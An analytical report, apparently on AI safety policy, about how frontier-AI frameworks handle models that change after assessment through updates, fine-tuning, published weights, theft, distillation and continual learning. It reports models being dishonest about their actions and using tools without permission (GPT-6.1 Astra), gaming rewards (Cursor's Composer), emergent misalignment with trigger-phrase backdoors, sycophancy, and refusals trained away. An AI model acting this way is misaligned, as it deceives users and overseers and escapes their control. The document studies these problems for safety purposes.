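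In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had happened. The update had done well in the company's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide the launch measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. It combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they might have caused the flattery.

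The assumption that AI systems come in separate versions held in one respect, since OpenAI tested an identifiable update before releasing it. But OpenAI had regarded the update as fairly subtle and had not announced it. Model names also gave outsiders little help in telling versions apart. Software developers could request a dated copy of GPT-4o that stayed the same, but "chatgpt-4o-latest" gave them whatever version OpenAI was currently using in ChatGPT.

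The Preparedness Framework covers harms far more severe than flattery, so it did not fail on its own terms. But an update could also make a model more willing to help with a weapon, or less honest about its own actions, without making it more capable. OpenAI's rule for incremental updates would not catch such a change. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch and would announce even subtle updates.

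A dispute earlier that month concerned which models need a public safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate one. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.1 solved about 55 percent of the problems on a standard software engineering test, while GPT-4o solved 33 percent. That was a large improvement for customers who had been using GPT-4o, but OpenAI released a stronger model, o3, two days later.

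GPT-4.1 was much better than its predecessor but still not OpenAI's best model. OpenAI's reasoning makes sense for dangerous abilities, because if a company has assessed a stronger model and found it safe enough, a weaker one probably adds little risk. Google similarly defines frontier models as those whose general abilities come near or exceed those of its other models. The reasoning works less well for behavior, because a weaker model may refuse fewer dangerous requests or be easier to trick. The missing system card does not show that OpenAI skipped its tests. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments", which again leaves the company to decide what is major.

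The most recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but canceled. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But the model was not always honest about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it did worse than its predecessor on the evaluations for both problems.

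GPT-6.1 was a more capable model, so a rule based on ability might well have required a new assessment. But the reason to stop it was its behavior, which tests of dangerous abilities would not have revealed. OpenAI found the problem because it also ran alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people want it to. OpenAI already had an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. These tests fill a gap in the published framework, which sets thresholds for a model's abilities but not for its honesty.

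Comparison with a predecessor worked well here because OpenAI wanted to know whether the new model had become worse. It would work less well if every version were slightly less honest than the one before, with no single drop large enough to stop a release. To catch such a gradual decline, a company also needs a fixed standard. OpenAI may have one, since it said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Another way to avoid slow decline is to test for old weaknesses, as OpenAI does when it tests Astra against jailbreaks from previous rounds. A weakness that returns should then show up even if the previous version did not have it.

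### Reports at fixed intervals

A developer can avoid arguments about what counts as a new version by assessing its models on a schedule. Anthropic does this in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the risks of Anthropic's "models and actions" as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Besides public models, Anthropic includes any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. It can analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

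In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards have changed since the last report and review decisions made since then to use riskier models internally. This can reveal problems that no single release would, such as a gradual weakening of monitoring. Google periodically reassesses one type of risk. It does this once a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control, and the reassessment can take the model's tendencies into account.

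The reporting schedule is slow compared with the pace of model releases. If Anthropic released a model the day after a report's coverage date, the next report might not appear for about seven months. Separate analyses of individual models are supposed to fill such gaps, but for public models they depend on a significant gain in capability, which a model like GPT-4o after its April update might not show. That update was rolled back within days, so a periodic report could only have described it afterward. Anthropic still publishes system cards with its releases, and is probably required to.

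A fixed interval between reports also covers more change as progress speeds up. At the ninefold annual rate in Anthropic's example, effective compute triples in six months. If progress were twice as fast, which the company would count as a dramatic acceleration, effective compute would triple in three months and rise ninefold in six. Anthropic would then need to publish twice as often to keep the same amount of change between reports.

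OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes an approach that seems more promising than tying reassessment to versions or dates. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. These could include a new version or a new way of using the old one. This ties reassessment to the reasons for the original decision, but it works only if the company lists the right conditions and someone watches for them. A slow change in behavior is easy to leave off such a list.

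### One model over its whole life

European regulators have largely stopped treating versions as separate models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission considers that a model's life cycle begins with its large pretraining run and that any further development by the same company, before or after release, is part of the same model. A company therefore cannot restart its legal duties by renaming an updated model. A different rule applies when outsiders modify the model.

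If an update never counts as a new model, something else has to trigger a reassessment. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that the justification for accepting its risks has been materially undermined. They also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These requirements are quite similar to Google's rule, but they add a regular schedule.

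California's SB 53 relies more on the assumption that AI systems come in separate versions. It requires a transparency report when a company releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The statute leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. This gives the frameworks' wording some legal weight but leaves it vague.

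Defining a model by its first big training run may treat two models with nearly identical capabilities as different, and treat a model as the same after months of reinforcement learning have changed it greatly. The more a model learns in later training, the harder it will be to say whether its base capabilities still come mainly from the foundational run, as Google's definition requires. The consequences for Google are limited because it promises additional testing of new versions anyway.

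### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They proposed basing the main legal duties on characteristics of the developer, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. Many of the risks come from what a company does as a whole, including its security, research and internal use of models, and rules that apply model by model handle these risks poorly. Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to ability as companies find other ways to improve their models.

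This approach would give companies much less reason to argue that an update is too small to count. A company would have the same duties whether it released one large update or eight small ones, and a regulator could look at models that never reach the public. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a voluntary step in this direction, since they cover the company's actions as well as its models.

One objection to a spending test is that it would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying the abilities of a larger one. A very large company might also meet the test through AI work that poses little risk. California's SB 53 reduces both problems by combining the two approaches. A developer has some duties if it has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and more duties if its annual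 revenue also exceeds $500 million. The revenue of affiliated companies counts too, so a developer cannot avoid the additional duties by splitting itself up.

Company-level rules also can't replace tests of particular models. Even if a regulator approves of a company's procedures, someone still has to decide when a model has changed enough to examine again. Testing showed OpenAI that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor. The model came only shortly after that predecessor, and an inspector who had approved of OpenAI's general practices that summer would have had no particular reason to expect the change.

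## Fine-tuned, distilled and openly released copies

A company decides when to update its own models but has less control over what others make from them. Businesses fine-tune a model on their own documents, hobbyists remove refusals from downloaded weights, and competitors train new models on a rival's answers. Models made in these ways are derivatives. The fixed-weights premise is that the model a company assessed stays unchanged and under the company's control, and derivatives put both parts in doubt.

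| Route | Who controls the result | Does a framework reassess it? | Can the company recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning through the company's service | The company hosts it, and the customer chooses the training data | OpenAI covers the decision to offer fine-tuning, but not each customer's model | Yes |
| Fine-tuning of published weights | Whoever downloads them | Only in advance, if the company tests fine-tuned versions before release | No |
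| Theft followed by modification | The thief | No, the frameworks rely on preventing the theft | No |
| Distillation | The developer of the new model | Only under that developer's own framework, if it has one | No, though the company can cut off access |

### Fine-tuning on the company's servers

When a company sells fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads examples, and the company trains and runs the fine-tuned model. The customer never receives the weights. The company can screen the examples, monitor how people use the model and delete it, so it keeps most of the control that the premise requires.

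OpenAI may reassess a model when it opens the model to fine-tuning, but it does not promise to assess each version a customer makes. It predicts that derivatives will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, but the wording covers only those OpenAI makes itself. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover its publicly deployed models, which would not naturally include a version that one customer trained for private use.

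Assessing the service once is reasonable if the company can foresee what fine-tuning will do. Studies from 2023 onward showed that a little further training can weaken a model's refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work that this can happen even when the training data is harmless. Losing refusals invalidates a safety argument that depends on the model refusing, but not OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities, which the company already runs on a variant that almost never refuses.

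Other effects of fine-tuning are harder to foresee. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including dangerous advice and praise for AI ruling over humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when a trigger phrase appeared, so a test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

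Later researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The effect was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the correlation between model size and severity was 0.67. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports no clear relationship with size across eight open models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. The role of size remains uncertain because both samples are small and the second study used only one training run per combination of model and dataset.

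The effect also seems to be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that minor features of the training data changed the results considerably. A few well-behaved examples appeared to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that recovery came from differences in response length. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then well behaved again.

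A company that runs a fine-tuning service could prevent much of this. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned their task before they became misaligned, and stopping the training early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90 percent of the task performance. Training in smaller steps, an option for services that do not give customers intermediate checkpoints, removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to partly predict how a fine-tuned model would score on particular questions. The company would still need to test separately for several kinds of bad behavior, because a low overall rate can hide a large change in one of them.

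The frameworks are poorly designed to catch this problem because it affects what a model tends to do but doesn't necessarily make the model more capable. They can miss a bad update for the same reason.

### Publishing the weights

A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of them. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, which warns that after publication "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The company also can't monitor what people do with the copies or close a user's account.

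Google allows for the open release of a model that has reached one of its critical thresholds. Such a model normally has to meet two conditions, one on deployment safeguards and one on protecting the weights from theft. Google can consider the second condition met if it judges that the "benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks." It gives the same reason, in almost the same words, for adjusting the security levels it recommends for misuse risks.

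The same exception covers the thresholds for AI research. A model at the highest of these could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost, and Google writes that unrestricted access to it "could be catastrophic". Google would presumably not publish such a model, but the framework leaves that decision to Google's judgment and does not explain how to weigh the benefits.

The condition on deployment safeguards still applies to a model with published weights, but monitoring, account moderation and user verification do not work on downloaded copies, and refusals are easy to train away. Google would probably have to argue that releasing the model adds little risk because similar models are already available with few protections. Its framework explicitly allows Google to consider this.

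### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Its framework calls for testing to include fine-tuning if the company plans to release a model's weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could modify a model like gpt-oss but not build one from scratch.

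Further training reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. The team then trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. The modified model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold, on every internal biology test except one, where it led by one point. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

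The cybersecurity training, which used 264 competition-style hacking puzzles, achieved little. The model's score on a separate set of professional puzzles changed by no more than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where an attacker must chain many steps together, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools.

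OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model had not reached High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also found that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. It did not test AI self-improvement, the third area in its framework, because it considered the model far from High there and thought fine-tuning unlikely to help much.

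This was a much better test than measuring how often the released model refuses, which is how developers had usually estimated the harm from open models. But the comparison with o3 does not show how far gpt-oss was from the threshold. In July 2025, weeks before the release, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology. The margin may have been as small as the gap between o3 and ChatGPT Agent, which were released three months apart.

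### How long a worst-case test stays valid

A company could use this kind of test to replace the premise that nobody will change the weights. It would already have tested the worst version it could make, but it would still have to assume that nobody else can make a much worse one.

At release, that assumption is fairly safe for a company like OpenAI, which used its best reinforcement learning methods and has more computing power than almost any attacker. It becomes less safe as training methods improve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used relatively little training data and simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by teaching the model the knowledge OpenAI had filtered out. Better software around the model can also raise its abilities without changing the weights.

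Suppose that a modified model scores 60 on a test where 75 indicates danger, and that better techniques add 5 points a year. If the company hosts the model and reassesses it every six months, it needs a margin of only 2.5 points at each assessment, and it can add safeguards when the margin falls close to that. If it has published the weights, the copies can reach 75 after three years, and the company can no longer do anything about them, even if it tests the model again and discovers the danger.

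The gains from new techniques may be small, however. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to make the model better at hacking, including training it on successful solutions from a precursor to o3, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional ones. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a copied program, but on a live system so many attempts would probably attract attention.

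Old models also become less attractive to attackers, who would be unlikely to start with gpt-oss in 2028 if much stronger open models were available. This makes the release of gpt-oss look safer, but not open models in general. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to High or Critical. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models lag closed ones by six to twelve months, which implies that they should have matched ChatGPT Agent by the summer of 2026.

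Worst-case fine-tuning therefore makes the premise true again, but only for a limited time and only for the dangers the company tests. A company that relies on it should leave a larger margin for a published model than for one it hosts, but the major frameworks do not specify how much larger.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A longer-lasting approach is to publish a model that is hard to make dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning are consistently enough for attackers to undo most safeguards added after the main training run. Their approach was instead to keep the model from learning the dangerous material.

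Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. A program flagged documents by searching for words on a list, and in one version a small AI classifier then reviewed the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

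The filtered models scored much lower on harmless biology questions used to measure knowledge of the filtered subjects. They were also much harder to retrain on the filtered material. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the older safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid some of the older safeguards, had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

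Attackers can get around this protection by supplying the missing facts. A filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a relevant passage, as a search tool might. An additional safeguard blocked this, but none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker with such a search tool could read the material directly, so the model might not add much.

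Each attack in this experiment took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost something like $100 to rent, while Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with thousands of times as much to spend. The experiment also used small models and multiple-choice questions, which measure knowledge better than practical skill. Filtering is probably less useful against hacking, which depends on general programming ability that developers want to keep.

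OpenAI's experience suggests that light filtering of training data is not enough. For gpt-oss, the company removed some hazardous biosecurity material and used about half as much data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose training data had not had the same reduction.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can modify them as freely as someone who downloads an open model. The frameworks address this risk only through security. OpenAI and Google link their security requirements to their capability thresholds. Anthropic recommends that developers at higher thresholds prevent even well-resourced groups from causing catastrophic harm with "stolen or modified model weights".

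Google sets a moderate level of security for models that could help with biological weapons. It reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model have limited resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. This is sensible if whoever steals the weights keeps them private, but a more capable group could steal them and post them online, which would make the model available to the people Google is worried about.

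A theft could also invalidate the original assessment. OpenAI adjusts its tests to the access it expects people to have, so it may not try fine-tuning a model it plans to keep on its own servers. Such a model could fall just below High and not need the security controls that High requires. A thief might then be able to raise it above the threshold with further training. OpenAI could reduce this risk by testing closed models the way it tested gpt-oss, or by applying the High security controls somewhat below the threshold.

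### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies often use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can also distill a company's model by sending it many questions and training on the answers. The original weights stay unchanged on the company's servers, so the fixed-weights premise can hold while the model's abilities spread to other models.

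In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

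The numbers have grown since. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported that Anthropic had told US senators that 25,000 fake accounts held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. That is about 1,160 exchanges per account, or perhaps 15 a day, which would look like ordinary use unless Anthropic could link the accounts. In September, Anthropic described five campaigns totalling nearly 200 million exchanges and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

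The US government supports the accusations. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It also reports that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation that month (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

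Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said that distillation is common across the industry and that the allegations are meant to hold China back. The agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September.

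The claim of large-scale collection is fairly well supported, since Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific researchers. How much the new models gained from it is less clear. Anthropic also argues that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies build. This is plausible, because a competitor can collect only the useful answers and leave out the refusals. But when the original model refuses, the competitor doesn't get the dangerous answer either. Distillation is therefore probably a poor way to copy knowledge about biological weapons from a well-protected model, and a better way to copy programming skills that are also useful for hacking.

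No framework requires the original company to assess models that competitors distill from its own. The developer of the new model might assess it, but METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with published safety frameworks includes none of the six companies in the advisory. The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious patterns, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm legitimate customers if the company suspects the wrong people.

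Distillation also weakens the argument that an open release adds little to existing risk. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies now say all three companies distilled American models. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which was in OpenAI's comparison, partly on data from GPT-4o. If so, abilities copied from closed models raise the level of risk that companies treat as already present, which makes the next open release easier to justify.

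### Who is responsible for a modified model

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, and takes on legal duties for it, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the model is one of the most capable, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

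Suppose a company trained a model using 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The modifier's threshold is then 10<sup>25</sup>. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 300 million tokens, about as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks, would take about 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. The modifier could do this about 55,000 times before reaching the threshold.

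Even a million-dollar attack could stay below the compute threshold. If a graphics processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, that money buys about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or 7 percent of the threshold. Someone could remove a model's refusals, or train it on dangerous biology, without becoming the provider of a new model under this rule.

The rule measures how much computing power a modification took, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the modification is. But computing power is fairly easy to estimate, and a high threshold spares the many businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes from duties designed for large developers. A much lower threshold would burden those businesses and do little about criminals, who would not report their modifications.

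A rule based on the kind of modification might work better. Regulators could require a short safety test from anyone who publishes a version of a model with its safeguards removed, or who sells a fine-tuned version for sensitive uses, however little computing power they used. A business that had accidentally caused emergent misalignment might then find it before its customers did.

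## Systems that keep learning after release

Fine-tuning is deliberate, but a system can also change through use. A chatbot may save notes about its users, and a company may retrain a coding model on suggestions that programmers accepted the same day. Continual learning is lasting change of this kind in what a system knows or does. It fits the fixed-weights premise less well than an announced update does, because the system may change without anyone ever deciding that it has become a different one.

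*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) describes a learning system by its internal state, which includes its notes, weights and anything else it carries over from earlier use. If *z* is the state and *x* is a request, the probability of an answer *y* is p(*y* | *z*, *x*). The state of a frozen system never changes, so a test result for *x* applies to every user on every day. In a learning system, each interaction can change *z*, but the testers measured only the system's behavior at the initial *z*.

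| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | Are the assessed weights still in use a week later? | Do users come to have different systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stored outside the weights | In wide use | Yes, but with new notes added | Yes |
| Temporary weight changes during a task | Mostly research | Yes, since the changes are discarded | Only while a task lasts |
| Frequent retraining on user feedback | In use in some coding tools | No | Mostly no |
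| Weights that update continuously | Research | No | Yes, if each copy learns separately |

### Memory stored outside the weights

A system with memory writes notes during a conversation and saves them in a separate store. When the user returns, software finds the relevant notes and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. Claude works this way, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, which compares the stored information to a web link or an attached file. Pacchiardi and colleagues also count "agent skills" as memory, which are saved instructions that an agent can load when needed.

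Memory is the only one of the four mechanisms in wide use. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights while people use them, and no large AI company seems to have announced a general-purpose product that does.

The weights therefore stay as they were when assessed, but the system's behavior may change. A company that tests a model with an empty memory is testing a system that regular users have only on their first day. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a company can at least delete a harmful document from memory, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. But someone must first notice which document is causing the trouble.

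### Temporary weight changes during a task

In test-time training, a system briefly trains on the problem in front of it. Given a few solved examples of a puzzle, it makes extra examples by rotating or flipping them, fine-tunes itself on the enlarged set, answers the question and discards the changes. (Lawfare uses the same term for continual learning in general.)

The gains can be large. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested the method on eight visual puzzles, using a model with one billion parameters. The model solved none of the puzzles with its weights fixed and all of them with the best human-designed training recipe. When it chose its own recipe, having practiced doing so, 72.5 percent of its attempts succeeded. The researchers had picked puzzles that the method could solve, so the average gain would be much smaller.

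Test-time training affects an assessment even though the weights return to normal afterward. A tester who doesn't try it could miss an ability that brief training brings out. A company that hosts its model can decide whether to offer the method and, if it does, include it in its tests. But anyone who downloads published weights can use the method without the company's permission.

### Frequent retraining on user feedback

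Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains some of its models on live feedback. It began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent.

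Each round of Tab's training needs data from the current model, so Cursor releases a new checkpoint, collects users' reactions to it and trains again, all within about two hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed fewer.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a more capable model that edits files and runs commands. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes it as an open-source base model that Cursor trained further. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that a full cycle takes about five hours. Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs tests to check that the new checkpoint is not significantly worse.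 If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint. At that pace, Cursor could release more than 30 checkpoints in a week.

Composer also learned two ways to cheat. Cursor had been leaving failed tool calls out of the training data, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and fixed both by changing how it calculated the reward.

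These are minor faults in a coding tool, but they show that live feedback can change a model's behavior in ways its developer did not intend. The same process could make a model less honest or less likely to refuse. Cursor's users mostly share one model at a time, so a test of the current checkpoint applies to nearly all of them. That would change if Cursor released versions tailored to particular organizations, which it is exploring.

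Cursor is not on METR's December 2025 list of companies with safety frameworks. It calls its practice unusual, since most providers release new models under new names every few months.

### Weights that update continuously

The most complete form of continual learning would remove the cycle of training, testing and release, and let the weights change as the system works. Zweiger and colleagues built an early version called SEAL. The model reads a passage, writes out some of its implications, and fine-tunes itself on what it has written. The researchers then ask it questions about the passage without showing it the text again. They reward the model for writing notes that lead to better answers, so it learns to write better training material for itself.

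Before any training on the passages, a model with seven billion parameters answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly. Training on the passages themselves raised the score to only 33.5 percent, while SEAL raised it to 47 percent. But as the model learned one passage after another, it gradually got worse at questions about the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The method is also slow, because testing each set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), still limited the model to choosing its training data and settings.

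Google is also working on the problem of forgetting. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Fast parts adapt to the current text, while slow ones preserve older knowledge. Behrouz and Mirrokni built a model called Hope on this principle and describe it as a proof of concept. *VisionHOPE* (September 2026) applied the idea to images.

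Forgetting matters for safety because a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how this tendency could wear away without any attack. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from their satisfaction would gradually learn to comply when users object.

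Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists what a company would need before it could trust a system that keeps learning after release: data quality, privacy, protection against forgetting and poisoned data, regression tests, audits, and a way to return to an earlier state. It predicts that this kind of learning will start in high-volume, high-value work with clear feedback, which is a fair description of Cursor's business.

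### Experiments on safety drift

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves, a problem they call "misevolution". In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked through a standard set of software repairs three times and wrote notes summarizing the strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those notes.

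A second agent had no memory but could reorganize its own workflow. At first it wrote a single answer. After 20 rounds of optimization on harmless coding problems, it wrote three and combined them. The weights of both agents stayed fixed.

| Response to requests for harmful code | Before | After | After, with a short added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory agent: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
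| Memory agent: produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow agent: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow agent: produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

One added instruction told the memory agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself, and another told the workflow agent to consider safety when combining answers. Both instructions improved safety, but neither agent became as safe as it had been at the start. The workflow agent had become less safe partly because its final step favored detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most harmful.

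The main comparison was between the memory agent with and without notes. Some of the drop may therefore come from putting a long text about coding before the request, rather than from anything specific the agent learned.

Another experiment tested agents that learn from customer ratings. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings followed by a new request. In one, a medical agent that had succeeded by reassuring people recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that followed the history against someone's interests in more than 60 percent of cases. Without the history, no model did so. The researchers designed the cases to elicit this behavior, so the figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in real products.

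The timing of the change may matter more than its size. In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, a service agent behaved safely until about the sixtieth and then suddenly got much worse. It had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and started to associate refunds with good ratings.

Safety declined more steadily in agents that retrained their own weights. Two models' safety scores trended downward over 200 steps of training on coding problems the models had set for themselves, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterward raised one self-trained model's score only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent. Regular testing could catch a steady decline like this but could easily miss a change that follows from a single conversation.

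All of these agents were research prototypes, without the monitoring and filters of a commercial product, and most of the models are now old. The results show that drift can happen under ordinary use, but not how common it is in current products.

### Whether memory adds only information

A company could reasonably argue that memory does not affect its assessment, because notes give a model information without changing its abilities. A user could also have pasted any text in a memory into a new conversation. If the company has tested the model against determined attackers who can type anything, it has in a sense tested the model with every possible memory.

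This argument works fairly well for raw ability. Qwen3-Coder could presumably write the harmful code before it had any notes, and the notes made it less likely to refuse. Like fine-tuning, the notes undermine a safety argument based on refusals, but not a test of what the model can do.

Information can also give a system an ability it lacks. A memory could hold the kind of passage that let O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answer questions about biological threats. Some memories contain methods as well as facts. The coding agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment, for example, kept notes on strategy to help with new repairs. An agent may also save a program it wrote for one task and reuse it in the next. When Shao and colleagues tested this with eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 percent of the time on average, often because the saved program had a security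 flaw.

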